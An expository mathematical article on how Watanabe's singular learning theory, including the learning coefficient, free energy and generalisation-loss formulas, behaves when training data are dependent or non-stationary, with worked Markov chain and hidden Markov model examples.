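# Singular learning theory when training data are dependent or change over time

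## Where Watanabe's theorems use independent, identically distributed samples

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics that describes how fast a model learns when many parameter settings give the same predictions, as they normally do in neural networks, mixture models, hidden Markov models and matrix factorisations. Sumio Watanabe began developing it in the late 1990s using algebraic geometry. People who study neural networks now use one of its quantities, the learning coefficient, to measure how complex a trained network is. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, introduces the theory to mathematicians as a precise account of generalisation for Bayesian learners, and leaves open whether it also predicts which solutions gradient descent finds.

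Watanabe's central theorems assume that samples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.): every sample comes from the same distribution, and none carries information about the others. Language models learn from text, where each word depends on the words before it, and developers often change the mix of sources during training. How much of the theory carries over depends on which steps of the proofs need the i.i.d. assumption. Three steps need it, but the learning coefficient can be defined without it.

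### The two formulas

Suppose data X_1, …, X_n come from an unknown true distribution q(x). A statistician chooses a model p(x|w), which assigns a probability density to x for each value of the parameter w, and a prior φ(w), a probability density that weights the parameters before any data arrive. The posterior is the prior times the likelihood p(X_1|w) ⋯ p(X_n|w), rescaled to integrate to one. The Bayesian prediction p(x|X_1, …, X_n) is the average of p(x|w) over the posterior. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, explicitly assumes that the training samples and the test sample are all drawn independently from q(x).

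The population loss L(w) is the expected value of −log p(X|w) when X comes from q. Its counterpart on the sample, the empirical loss L_n(w), is the average of −log p(X_i|w) over the n observations. Write w0 for a parameter that minimises L (there may be infinitely many), and K(w) = L(w) − L(w0) for the excess loss. Two further quantities measure how well the model and prior do as a whole. The free energy is minus the log of the probability that they jointly give to the sample,

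F_n = −log ∫ p(X_1|w) ⋯ p(X_n|w) φ(w) dw,

and the generalisation loss G_n is the expected value of −log p(X|X_1, …, X_n) for a fresh X from q. Lower is better for both.

The theorems tie these two quantities to a pair of numbers, the learning coefficient λ and its multiplicity m:

F_n = nL_n(w0) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_p(1)

E[G_n] = L(w0) + λ/n + o(1/n)

Here O_p(1) is a random remainder that stays bounded in probability, and o(1/n) is one that shrinks faster than 1/n. Watanabe (2022) derives both formulas in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) traces the free energy formula to Main Theorem 6.2 of Watanabe's 2009 book and notes that the theory is asymptotic, so it describes large n but guarantees nothing at any particular n.

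A regular model has a single best parameter, with positive curvature in every direction around it. In such a model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, where d is the number of parameters, which gives the classical penalty of (1/2) log n per parameter. In singular models, λ is at most d/2 under an ordinary positive prior, and often far smaller. For example, Watanabe showed in *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines* (1999) that the four-parameter network a·tanh(bx) + c·tanh(dx) has λ = 2/3 rather than 2 when the true function is zero.

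The λ/n term agrees with simulation results at modest sample sizes. Watanabe (2022), in *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source*, drew 200 noisy 8×8 matrices whose mean had rank 2 and fitted a model that allowed rank 6. The model has λ = 24, while half its number of independent parameters is 30. The λ/n term therefore predicts an excess loss of 24/200 = 0.12, and the average over 200 repetitions was 0.117. The Akaike information criterion, a classical estimate that counts parameters, gave 0.150.

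The formulas also need conditions unrelated to sampling. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, assumes that the parameter set is bounded, that the dependence on w is smooth (analytic), and that the mean square of the log-likelihood ratio log p(x|w0)/p(x|w) is at most a constant times its mean. The last condition holds if the model can represent q exactly or is regular. If the model is singular and cannot represent q exactly, the condition can fail, and the free energy may then behave differently even with i.i.d. data.

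### The learning coefficient as a volume

Let V(ε) be the prior probability of the parameters with K(w) ≤ ε, that is, the share of parameter space that is within ε of optimal. As ε goes to zero, V(ε) behaves like a constant times

ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

and this is what λ and m mean. A small λ means that nearly optimal parameters are plentiful.

A two-parameter model shows how the numbers arise. The data are normal with mean 0 and variance 1/2. The model has parameters a and b, each with a uniform prior on [−1, 1], and predicts a normal distribution with mean ab and variance 1/2. Every pair with a = 0 or b = 0 reproduces the true distribution, so the best parameters form a cross. The excess loss is K(a,b) = a²b², which Levine also uses as the simplest singular case.

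The condition a²b² ≤ ε is the same as |ab| ≤ √ε. The four quadrants of the square are alike, so take a and b between 0 and 1. For a below √ε, every b is allowed, which contributes an area of √ε. For larger a, b can run up to √ε/a, and integrating that from a = √ε to 1 contributes √ε · log(1/√ε). Together:

V(ε) = √ε · (1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

The power of ε is 1/2 and one factor of log(1/ε) appears, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The regular loss a² + b² on the same square has V(ε) = πε/4, so λ = 1 = d/2. At ε = 0.0001, the region where the loss is below ε covers 5.6% of the square for the singular loss and about 0.008% for the regular loss.

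For harder functions, Watanabe uses Hironaka's resolution of singularities, a theorem from algebraic geometry. It gives new coordinates u in which K becomes a product of even powers, u_1^(2k_1) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d), and the prior, multiplied by the volume factor of the coordinate change, becomes a positive function times |u_1^(h_1) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)|. Then λ is the smallest of the ratios (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), and m is the largest number of coordinates that attain it together. The function a²b² is already such a product, with both k's equal to 1 and both h's equal to 0. Both coordinates give a ratio of 1/2, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2, which agrees with the area calculation.

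A rough argument links volume to free energy. After n samples, the likelihood of w relative to w0 is about exp(−nK(w)), so most of the marginal likelihood comes from parameters with K(w) below about 1/n. Their prior probability is V(1/n), which is of order n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Its negative log gives the free energy terms λ log n − (m−1) log log n.

The definition of λ uses K and the prior but no sample, and K depends on q only through the expected loss on one observation. Fitting the same p(x|w) to an i.i.d. sequence and to a heavily dependent one whose individual observations have the same distribution q gives the same K, and therefore the same λ and m. Dependence can still change how F_n and G_n relate to λ.

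The free energy formula also has a local version, which matters whenever a model can solve its task in more than one way. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, cuts the prior into finitely many pieces, each covering one region of parameter space. Region j has its own best parameter w_j and its own coefficient λ_j, and its local free energy is

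nL(w_j) + λ_j log n,

up to terms of order log log n. The posterior probability of a region is proportional to exp(−local free energy), so the region with the smallest value takes nearly all of it. Suppose one region has λ_1 = 1 and a second has λ_2 = 3 but a loss lower by 0.01. The simpler region wins as long as 0.01·n is less than 2 log n, which lasts until n is about 1,460. Past that the posterior moves to the more accurate region. Watanabe calls such a jump a phase transition. Researchers who estimate a local learning coefficient (LLC) near the weights of a trained network are after the λ_j of the region where training ended up.

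Watanabe writes this formula with the population loss L. For an actual data set, L_n replaces L, and if the samples are i.i.d., the difference between two regions' total losses fluctuates by order √n. A single run can therefore switch between regions earlier or later than the formula predicts.

### Three steps that need the assumption

The proofs first require the empirical loss L_n(w) to approach the population loss L(w). For a fixed w this is the law of large numbers, and it is why K governs the posterior. Identical distribution alone gives E[L_n(w)] = L(w), but for L_n(w) to converge to L(w), the samples must also be independent or satisfy a condition that can replace independence.

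In the 1999 proof, Watanabe bounds the expected free energy from above with Jensen's inequality. This step uses only one fact about the data, that E[L_n(w)] = L(w), so it works for any data whose individual observations have distribution q, however strongly they depend on each other. For all such data, the expected value of F_n − nL_n(w0) is at most λ log n − (m−1) log log n plus a constant. Dependence therefore cannot raise the expected penalty above the i.i.d. rate, though it can lower the penalty below that rate. Watanabe uses independence for the matching lower bound, where he needs the fluctuations of L_n around L, divided by √K(w) and multiplied by √n, to stay bounded over all parameters at once.

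Controlling those fluctuations is the hard part of the theory, because near the optimal set both the fluctuation and √K(w) go to zero. In the two-parameter model, with x̄ for the sample mean, the excess empirical loss is

K_n(a,b) = a²b² − 2ab·x̄.

Dividing the random part by √K = |ab| leaves 2x̄ times the sign of ab. This flips as one crosses either arm of the cross, and on the cross itself it is 0/0. Dividing by the signed product ab instead leaves 2x̄ everywhere, with no jump. Resolution of singularities makes this repair possible in general. In the new coordinates, as Watanabe shows, the excess empirical loss always takes the form

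K_n = u^(2k) − u^k ξ_n(u)/√n,

where u^k stands for the product of the u_j^(k_j), and ξ_n(u) is a random function that makes sense on the optimal set as well. In the example, ξ_n is just 2√n·x̄.

By a central limit theorem, ξ_n converges to a Gaussian process as n grows. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. The convergence has to be uniform in u because the integral for F_n runs over the whole parameter space. Independence also determines the size of the fluctuations. The covariance of ξ_n(u) and ξ_n(v) is a double sum over pairs of samples, and for independent samples every term that pairs two different samples is zero. The covariance therefore equals that of a single observation at every n. In the example, ξ_n has variance exactly 2.

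This step needs different assumptions for free energy and generalisation loss. For F_n, substituting t = nu^(2k) in the integral gives a factor n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1), fixed by geometry, times a random integral that contains ξ_n. After taking logs, ξ_n affects only the O_p(1) remainder. The λ log n term therefore doesn't require a Gaussian limit; it is enough that ξ_n stays bounded in probability, uniformly in u, which holds for many dependent sequences.

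Dependence between samples can break the λ/n formula even when it leaves λ log n intact. In Watanabe's derivation, n times the excess of G_n over L(w0) is λ plus half the difference of two random terms. One measures how far the posterior has followed the noise ξ_n, and the other is the rescaled posterior variance of the log-likelihood on a fresh observation. Their expected values cancel by integration by parts for Gaussian processes. This cancellation requires the noise in the training set to have the same covariance as one fresh observation, which independence guarantees.

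The remaining use of the assumption is the identity E[G_n] = E[F_(n+1)] − E[F_n], and most of it survives for any data whatever. Since exp(−F_n) is the probability that model and prior give to the first n observations, dividing consecutive values gives a conditional probability:

F_(n+1) − F_n = −log p(x_(n+1) | x_1, …, x_n).

This is the chain rule of probability applied to the model, and it holds however the data were generated, even if an adversary chose them. For a coin with unknown heads probability w and a uniform prior, the model assigns successive probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4 to the sequence heads, heads, tails. Their product is 1/12, which is also the integral of w²(1−w) from 0 to 1. The increments sum to F_n, which is therefore the total log loss of a forecaster who predicts each observation from the ones before it.

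Independence is needed only to read the increment of the free energy as the loss on a fresh sample. In an extreme case where that reading fails, a fair coin is tossed once and the result is copied forever. Each observation taken alone is a fair coin toss, so q gives heads probability 1/2. After 100 heads, the model gives heads probability 101/102, and the next increment is about 0.01. On a fresh toss of a fair coin, the same model's average loss would be about 2.3, much worse than the 0.69 it would get by guessing 1/2. The increment is the loss on the next observation in the sequence, which is a fresh sample from q when the data are i.i.d. but a copy here. Watanabe uses independence in the same way to equate expected leave-one-out cross-validation loss with the expected generalisation loss at n−1 samples.

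Even with i.i.d. data, taking differences of the free energy formula does not prove the λ/n law, because a bounded remainder can change by more than λ/n between n and n+1. The 1999 paper therefore states only that if the generalisation error has an asymptotic expansion, its leading term is λ/n. The later derivation through ξ_n removes this condition.

### De Finetti's theorem as a defence of the assumption

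Watanabe argues that the i.i.d. assumption adds nothing to what a Bayesian already assumes. Drawing w from a prior and then multiplying the likelihoods p(x_1|w) ⋯ p(x_n|w) gives every reordering of the data the same probability, which makes the sequence exchangeable. By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite exchangeable sequence is always a mixture of i.i.d. sequences, so it can be generated by drawing a distribution q at random and then drawing every observation independently from q. Watanabe concludes that anyone who writes the likelihood as a product has already accepted that some unknown q exists and that the data are independent draws from it. Watanabe calls it "a mathematical contradiction" to write the product and reject q.

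The copied coin sequence is completely dependent, but it is exchangeable because all its entries are equal. De Finetti's theorem splits it into two cases, q = "always heads" and q = "always tails". In the first case, a fresh sample is another head, the loss on it is 0.01, and the identity between G_n and the free energy increment holds again. This kind of dependence comes from uncertainty about a fixed source, and the i.i.d. theory covers it after conditioning on that source.

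The argument is weaker as a defence of the theorems for ordered data, because it concerns the modeller's commitments. Someone can fit a product likelihood to daily temperatures for convenience while knowing that warm days cluster, and how F_n behaves on those temperatures depends on the actual weather. Watanabe acknowledges this in the same paper. He allows q to be an abstraction in the modeller's mind, says the paper's evaluation has a scientifically objective meaning only when there are outside grounds for believing in q, and leaves samples that are neither independent nor exchangeable, such as time series, for separate discussion. A modeller can also easily avoid the argument by writing the likelihood as a product of conditional probabilities p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1), w), the form language models use within a passage. Such a model treats order as meaningful, so de Finetti's theorem doesn't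 apply to it.

### Dependence and changing distributions

Data can fail to be i.i.d. because observations depend on each other or because their distribution changes over time, and these two failures undermine different parts of Watanabe's proofs.

A few terms from probability theory distinguish harmless dependence from harmful dependence. A sequence is stationary if the distribution of any block of observations is the same whenever the block starts. Suppose the first day is dry or wet with equal odds, and each later day repeats the previous day's weather with probability 0.9. This sequence is stationary even though consecutive days are strongly related, and the copied coin is stationary too.

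The two examples differ in ergodicity. A stationary sequence is ergodic if averages along one long run converge to the true expectations. In the weather example, the share of dry days tends to 1/2 in every long record. The copied coin isn't ergodic because its average is always 0 or 1 rather than 1/2. The law of large numbers holds for stationary, ergodic data, so the first step of Watanabe's proofs still works at each fixed w.

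Mixing is a stronger condition than ergodicity and requires the distant past to become nearly irrelevant to the present. In the weather example, the correlation between two days k days apart is 0.8^k, which is about 0.11 at ten days and 0.01 at twenty. The mixing time is the number of steps it takes for the dependence to become negligible. For Markov chains, where the next state depends only on the current one, the usual bound on dependence decays geometrically, at a rate set by an eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses this form. A sequence that alternates strictly between dry and wet from a random start is ergodic but doesn't mix, because one observation determines all later ones.

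Mixing data behave like a smaller i.i.d. sample. In the weather example, the variance of the long-run average is nine times what it would be under independence, so 900 days estimate the share of dry days about as precisely as 100 independent draws. Similarly, for neural networks, a theorem in *Generalization Error Bounds on Deep Learning with Markov Datasets* (2022) bounds the generalisation error with a term of order 1/√n, as for i.i.d. data, but with a larger constant. Because this is an upper bound, it doesn't show whether an exact term like λ/n still holds.

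The last term is the martingale difference, a random quantity whose expected value is zero given everything that came before. For example, a gambler might bet on fair coin tosses and double the stake after each loss. The size of each win or loss depends on earlier tosses, so the bets are dependent, but the expected gain on each bet is zero given those tosses. Sums of martingale differences obey a central limit theorem under fairly mild conditions because, as with independent terms, the cross terms between different times average to zero. In a sequence model whose conditional probabilities are correct at w0, the derivative of log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1), w) at w0 is a martingale difference, whatever the dependence in the data.

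A changing distribution causes a problem at an earlier step than dependence does, because it makes the definition of L(w) ambiguous. Take independent tosses of a coin that lands heads half the time for the first n/2 tosses and 90% of the time afterwards. "The expected loss on a sample" then has at least two meanings. A heads probability of 0.7 minimizes the expected loss averaged over all n tosses, but 0.9 minimizes it for the next toss. A forecaster who uses 0.7 for the next toss has an expected loss about 0.12 higher per toss than necessary, and more data of the same kind will not reduce this excess. Each choice of L gives its own K and its own set of best parameters, and λ can differ between them. One therefore has to choose a loss before asking whether Watanabe's formulas hold for such data.

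## A Markov chain in which the learning coefficient survives dependence

The dry-and-wet weather sequence belongs to a family of two-state Markov chains that switch state with probability r at each step. For the weather, r = 0.1. A small enough r makes the dependence between neighbouring states as strong as we like, yet Watanabe's theorem still applies exactly to a model of the switching.

Suppose a statistician models the switching probability as r + ab, where r is the true value and a and b are unknown. The prior is uniform on the square where both a and b lie between −c and c. To keep r + ab strictly between 0 and 1, c² must be less than both r and 1 − r. The model is correct exactly when a = 0 or b = 0, so the best parameters form a cross, as in the earlier two-parameter example.

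The states depend on each other, but the switches don't. Whether the chain switches at one step has no bearing on whether it switches at the next, so the switches are independent tosses of a coin with heads probability r. Together with the starting state they determine the whole sequence. If N of the n steps are switches, the likelihood is

(r + ab)^N (1 − r − ab)^(n−N),

which is the likelihood of n coin tosses. The free energy of the chain is therefore the free energy of the coin, plus a constant if the model also assigns a probability to the starting state.

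In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) state the hypotheses of Watanabe's free energy theorem for i.i.d. outcomes from a finite alphabet. The switches satisfy these hypotheses. The parameter set is a closed square. The log-likelihood ratio is analytic because r + ab never reaches 0 or 1. The uniform prior puts some weight on parameters that are slightly worse than optimal, and the condition on the variance of the log-likelihood ratio holds because the model contains the truth.

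The excess loss is

K(a,b) = r log[r/(r+ab)] + (1−r) log[(1−r)/(1−r−ab)] ≈ a²b² / (2r(1−r)),

where the approximation holds near the cross. For small ε, the condition K ≤ ε is the same as |ab| ≤ δ, with δ close to √(2r(1−r)ε), and the area calculation from the earlier example gives

V(ε) ≈ (δ/c²) · (1 + log(c²/δ)).

Since δ is proportional to √ε, this is of order √ε log(1/ε) for every value of r, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

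At n = 1000 the leading penalty terms are ½ log 1000 − log log 1000 = 3.45 − 1.93, or about 1.5, compared with 6.9 for the classical (d/2) log n. The penalty is even smaller than that of a model with a single parameter s in place of the product ab and a uniform prior on s, for which the leading term is 3.45. This is because uniform priors on a and b give their product the density log(c²/|s|)/(2c²), which is infinite at the true value, s = 0. The leading terms also approximate the full penalty fairly well when the square is large. For r = 1/2 and c = 0.7, integrating the likelihood over the square gives an average penalty of about 1.4.

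Let r = 0.01, so that the chain stays in a state for 100 steps on average. Neighbouring states then have correlation 1 − 2r = 0.98, and the average state over a long run has (1 + 0.98)/(1 − 0.98) = 99 times the variance it would have with independent draws. At r = 0.99, the chain switches at nearly every step, the correlation is −0.98, and the variance is 1/99 of its value with independent draws. In both cases, λ and m are the same as at r = 1/2, where the states are i.i.d.

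The lower-order terms of the free energy do depend on r. A given error in the switching probability produces a larger K when switches are rare. For the same small ab, K is about 25 times larger at r = 0.01 than at r = 1/2. With the same square, this raises the free energy by ½ log 25, about 1.6, in the limit of large n.

That limit becomes accurate only at large n. At r = 0.01 the square must be tiny, and 1000 steps contain only about ten switches. By Jensen's inequality, the average penalty is at most n times the prior average of K. With c² = 0.005 and n = 1000, this bound is about 0.15, well below the 1.5 from the leading terms. The parameters in the square are barely distinguishable with that much data, and logarithmic growth begins only when n is in the tens of thousands.

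The λ/n law holds here too. The next switch is independent of everything before it, so the next observation in the sequence is a fresh sample, unlike in the copied coin, and the expected excess loss in predicting it is about 1/(2n). The posterior also moves within the cross as it would for a coin. Levine describes how the posterior share of the most degenerate optimal parameters grows with n. In this chain, the crossing point a = b = 0 has the same λ as the arms and differs only in multiplicity, so its share grows slowly relative to theirs, in proportion to log n.

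### Other chains with visible states

The switching chain is a special case because its switches are i.i.d. coin tosses. If rain follows a dry day with probability 0.1 and a wet day with probability 0.6, the switches also depend on each other. A weaker structure remains, and for finite chains it is nearly enough to preserve the learning coefficient.

Take a chain with finitely many states, which the statistician observes directly. Its true transition probabilities are p0(j|i), the model has p(j|i,w), and some parameter w0 reproduces the truth. Over n steps, the log-likelihood ratio between the truth and w is a sum of conditional terms,

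log [p0(X_t | X_(t−1)) / p(X_t | X_(t−1), w)].

If the chain is now in state i, the expected value of the next term is D_i(w), the expected excess loss of the model's forecast from that state. In the long run the chain spends a share π(i) of its time in state i, and these shares form its stationary distribution. The excess loss is therefore

K(w) = Σ_i π(i) D_i(w).

Subtracting D_i(w) from each term of the log-likelihood ratio leaves a martingale difference. The variance of the sum of these differences is therefore the sum of their variances, however slowly the chain moves between its states.

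Slow movement does affect the subtracted part, which adds up over the whole run to Σ_i N_i D_i(w), where N_i is the number of visits to state i. In a slow chain, N_i can stay far from nπ(i) for a long time. But every D_i(w) is nonnegative, and on the optimal set D_i(w) = 0 for every state with π(i) > 0. So once each N_i is within 10% of nπ(i), the sum is within 10% of nK(w) for all w at once. A 10% error in K shifts the free energy by about λ log 1.1, which is 0.05 when λ = 1/2.

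A proof along these lines needs the chain to be ergodic, so that the share of visits to each state converges to its stationary probability. A chain that enters room A or room B at its first step and never leaves is not ergodic. Suppose the switching probability in room A is r + ab, while in room B each of two states has its own free switching parameter. A run in A then has λ = 1/2 and m = 2, and a run in B has λ = 1 and m = 1. No single K applies to both, though one can condition on the room, as with the copied coin.

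The proof also requires the transition probabilities to be analytic in w and, for transitions that occur, bounded away from zero. Without analyticity there may be no λ, even for i.i.d. data. Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources*, describe a coin that lands heads with probability close to exp(−1/θ) and whose true θ is 0. All derivatives of the loss are zero at that point, but the loss is positive nearby. The penalty then grows like log log n, which is slower than any positive multiple of log n.

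The last ingredient is a martingale central limit theorem that holds uniformly over the parameter space. In Watanabe's resolved coordinates, the martingale part divided by u^k has to converge to a Gaussian process for all u together. With finitely many states, the data enter only through the number of times each transition occurs, so the random function is a finite sum in which each term is a random number multiplied by a fixed analytic function of u. An ordinary central limit theorem for those random numbers is then enough. Chains with infinitely many or continuous states need a uniform theorem and some control of rare, extreme observations.

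With these ingredients, F_n follows the usual formula, with λ and m determined by the averaged K. The λ/n law should also hold for a fresh transition that starts from the stationary distribution. Its derivation requires the training noise to have the same covariance as one fresh observation, and the martingale property ensures this. One would still have to bound some moments, because convergence in distribution alone doesn't imply that expected losses converge.

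A state that the chain visits only finitely often has π(i) = 0, so its D_i drops out of K. For example, the switching chain can be given a starting state from which the first step leads to one of the two regular states with unknown probability θ and to the other with probability 1 − θ. K does not depend on θ, so λ stays at 1/2. Only the first step depends on θ, and with a uniform prior on θ it multiplies the marginal likelihood by 1/2, which adds log 2 = 0.69 to the free energy at every n. Counting parameters would instead add another ½ log n for θ, or 3.45 at n = 1000.

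An exception occurs when the model's probability for such an early transition goes to zero on part of the optimal set, because the transition then acts like a change of prior. If that probability is a², the marginal likelihood has a factor of a², which vanishes along one arm of the cross. The learning coefficient is still 1/2, but the multiplicity drops from 2 to 1, so the log log n saving disappears.

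### Fitting a first-order chain to data with longer memory

Everything so far assumed that the model contains the true process. Suppose instead that each step repeats the previous step's choice, to switch or to stay, with probability 0.9. The sequence then alternates for about ten steps and stays in one state for about ten, and in the long run half of all steps are switches. The best forecast of the next state uses the last two states.

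A first-order chain with switching probability ½ + s fits best at s = 0, where its loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69 per step. Predicting from the last two states would reduce the loss to 0.33. Let Z_t be 1 for a switch and −1 for a stay. At s = 0, the derivative of the model's log-likelihood for one step is 2Z_t, which has expected value 1.6 after a switch and −1.6 after a stay. Because these values aren't zero, the derivative isn't a martingale difference. The cross terms in the variance of ΣZ_t no longer cancel, and the variance is about 9n instead of n. The variance per step, here 9, is called the long-run variance.

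The free energy hardly notices. Relative to s = 0, the total loss on the sample is close to 2ns² − 2s·ΣZ_t, and integrating over s gives a penalty of

½ log n − (ΣZ_t)²/(2n) + a constant.

The middle term averages −4.5, compared with −0.5 for independent switches. This lowers the expected free energy by 4 at every large n and does not change the coefficient of log n.

The generalisation loss changes at leading order. The posterior mean of s is about ΣZ_t/(2n), with nine times the variance it would have under independence. The expected excess loss on a fresh transition is therefore 4.5/n instead of 0.5/n, but on the next step of the same sequence it is still 0.5/n. The posterior is shifted toward the chain's recent behaviour, which is a slightly better than average guide to its next step, and this reduces the excess loss by 4/n. The free energy F_n keeps its ½ log n term because its increments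 measure the loss on the next step.

For regular models in general, the same calculation gives

E[G_n] − L(w0) ≈ (1/2n) · [d + tr((V_∞ − V_1) J^(−1))],

where tr is the trace, J is the matrix of second derivatives of L at w0, V_1 is the covariance of the log-likelihood's derivative at a single step, and V_∞ is its long-run covariance. In the example J = V_1 = 4 and V_∞ = 36, which gives 4.5/n. If the data are independent, V_∞ equals V_1 even when the model is wrong. If the model is correct, the two are equal even when the data are dependent, by the martingale property. It takes a wrong model and dependent data together to break the λ/n law in a regular model, and the excess can move either way. If each step reversed the previous choice with probability 0.9, the long-run variance of Z_t would be 1/9, and the excess on a fresh transition only about 0.06/n.

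Replacing s with the product ab makes the example singular. Near the cross ab = 0, K is then 2a²b², so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The free energy keeps both logarithmic terms because the noise is larger but still bounded. The excess loss on a fresh transition again tends to 4.5/n, so estimating λ from the test loss would give 4.5, nine times the true value.

Even the free energy result requires the correlations to decay fast enough that their sum is finite. If the correlation between Z_t and Z_(t+k) fell only as 1/√k, the variance of ΣZ_t would grow like n^1.5, and the term (ΣZ_t)²/(2n) would grow like √n and outgrow the logarithm. Other singular models can also violate another of Watanabe's hypotheses, relatively finite variance, when they do not contain the truth.

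### Published theorems for dependent data

For regular models that contain the truth, Lattimore and Hutter prove that the expected penalty is at most (d/2) log(n/2π) plus bounded terms, even when the source is dependent and non-stationary. A Markov chain with N states has d = N(N−1) free transition probabilities, so the bound grows as ½N(N−1) log n, which matches the best worst-case rate for such chains.

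Their main extra condition restricts how the curvature of the expected log-likelihood ratio can change over time. They show why it matters with a coin whose heads probability at step n is θ + a_n(θ − ½)², capped at 1. At θ = ½ the Fisher information, a measure of curvature, is the same at every step. But if a_n grows fast enough, the range of θ that fits the data shrinks much faster than 1/√n, and the penalty exceeds ½ log n by an amount that grows without limit. A chain with fixed transition probabilities avoids this problem because the conditional loss is the same each time the chain visits a given state.

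Lattimore and Hutter also sketch a partly singular case. If all derivatives of the expected log-likelihood ratio below an even order k vanish at the true parameter, their bound becomes (d/k) log n. In the switching chain, this applies at the crossing point a = b = 0, where the first non-zero derivative is of order four. The bound there is (2/4) log n, which has the right λ and lacks only the −log log n term. At any other point of the cross, the second derivative is non-zero and their general theorem gives only log n, even though the distribution of the data is the same. The paper does not give a matching lower bound.

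Morawski, Després and Rehm (2025), in *How Patterns Dictate Learnability in Sequential Data*, study how much information the first k observations carry about the later ones. For a stationary, weakly dependent family with p parameters drawn from a prior, this information grows as (p/2) log k, so each further observation adds about p/(2k). For a Markov chain of order m with known parameters, the gain is zero from the mth observation on, so p/(2k) measures only the learning of the parameters. This is the λ/n law for regular models, with λ = p/2 and n = k. They assume a single best parameter with positive curvature in every direction, which excludes singular models.

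Results that allow the model to be wrong are weaker. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, assumes that the log-likelihood per step converges for each hypothesis θ, and writes h(θ) for the long-run rate at which the log-likelihood of θ falls behind that of the true process. Let J(θ) now stand for the excess of h(θ) over the best rate available under the prior. Under conditions that tie the prior to the data, the posterior density at θ shrinks like exp(−tJ(θ)) after t steps, and the posterior probability of any set of hypotheses whose best rate is worse than the overall best tends to zero. If J(θ) = 0.01, the density at θ falls by a factor of about e^10, or 22,000, after 1000 steps, apart from corrections that grow more slowly than any exponential.

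In Shalizi's main example, the data come from the "even process", in which runs of 1s always have even length and runs of 0s can have any length. To know whether a run of 1s may stop, one has to count back to where it began, so no Markov chain of finite order reproduces the process. The hypotheses are the binary Markov chains of every finite order with strictly positive transition probabilities. All of them are wrong, but chains of sufficiently high order come arbitrarily close to the process, and the posterior moves toward them.

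The conditions on the prior are needed because without them it might favour hypotheses that predict endless repetition of exactly the data seen so far. Such a hypothesis fits perfectly until the data stop repeating, and then there is always another that predicts repetition of the longer data set. Shalizi calls the condition that controls how quickly the log-likelihoods converge crucial, but concedes that it is awkward to check.

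None of these theorems contains a λ log n term, because they concern exponential rates and λ log t divided by t goes to zero. On the set of best parameters J(θ) = 0, so the theorems don't determine how the posterior is distributed over and around that set, which is what λ and m describe. A further theorem comes closer by showing that, under an additional condition, nearly all the posterior lies within ε_t of the best rate, for suitable sequences ε_t that shrink more slowly than 1/t. Unlike Shalizi's theorem, Watanabe's theory works at the scale 1/n and also measures the prior volume there.

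Ergodicity alone is unlikely to supply the missing term when the model is wrong. Shalizi's annotated bibliography, *Statistical Learning Theory with Dependent Data* (2009), includes a theorem by Adams and Nobel on classes of finite VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility. Averages over such a class converge uniformly for every ergodic process, but the convergence can be arbitrarily slow, whereas Watanabe's argument requires fluctuations of order 1/√n.

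No published theorem appears to give the full singular expansion, with its λ log n and (m−1) log log n terms, for Markov chains or for ergodic data in general. Matsumoto and Watanabe (2009), in *Structure estimation using time-dependent data in hidden Markov models*, wrote that learning theory for time-dependent data was "not yet established", and used numerical experiments instead. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) derives a free energy formula with a λ log n term, but for regret in reinforcement learning rather than for the log loss on an observed sequence. Troiani and Murfet relate the marginal likelihood to the length of computer programs by an inequality that holds for every binary string, however it was produced. They assume independent draws only when they introduce the λ log n term.

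The general argument for chains with visible states is therefore a sketch, although Watanabe's theorem applies to the switching chain without modification. For finite chains and correct models, the free energy part looks close to a complete proof. The proof of the λ/n law still needs the moment bounds, and extending the argument to wrong models would require a limit theorem for sums that are no longer martingales.

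## Hidden Markov models with too many states

A hidden Markov model describes a Markov chain that nobody observes directly. Suppose someone in a windowless office can follow the weather only through a noisy humidity gauge. The weather switches between dry and wet as before, and each day's reading comes from one distribution if the day is dry and another if it is wet. Researchers use such models in speech recognition and molecular biology, where the hidden states might be the shapes a protein can take.

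A model with k hidden states has k(k−1) free transition probabilities. If d numbers describe the distribution of readings in each state, it also has kd emission parameters, for a total of k(k−1+d) parameters. The likelihood of a sequence is a sum over every hidden path that could have produced it.

Statisticians rarely know the right number of states in advance, and a hidden Markov model with too many is singular. Its observations also depend on each other, so it can be used to test singular learning theory on dependent data.

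### Where an extra state can hide

Suppose the true model has two states, dry and wet, and the statistician fits three. Gassiat and Rousseau (2014), in *About the posterior distribution in hidden Markov models*, describe a general way to reproduce the true model by splitting one state into copies, here wet-A and wet-B. Both copies have the same distribution of readings as the original wet state and the same probability of changing to dry. The probabilities of entering the two copies only have to add up to the original one. If wet follows dry with probability 0.1, the larger model can use 0.03 and 0.07, or any other split.

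Each of the three rows of the transition matrix has one such free split, so these parameters form a three-dimensional set. With d = 1 the model has nine parameters. Near a typical point of the set, K grows no faster than the squared distance in the other six directions, so λ is at most 6/2 = 3, compared with 9/2 = 4.5 for a regular model.

The extra state can also go unused. If neither true state ever transitions to it, its distribution of readings and its exit probabilities can take any value. The two families of solutions intersect, as the arms of the cross did in the earlier examples.

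The simplest case has one true state and two fitted ones. Let the data be independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and let the model's states have means γ1 and γ2 and variance 1. The chain moves from state 1 to state 2 with probability p and back with probability q. If both means are 0, p and q have no effect on the model's distribution of the data.

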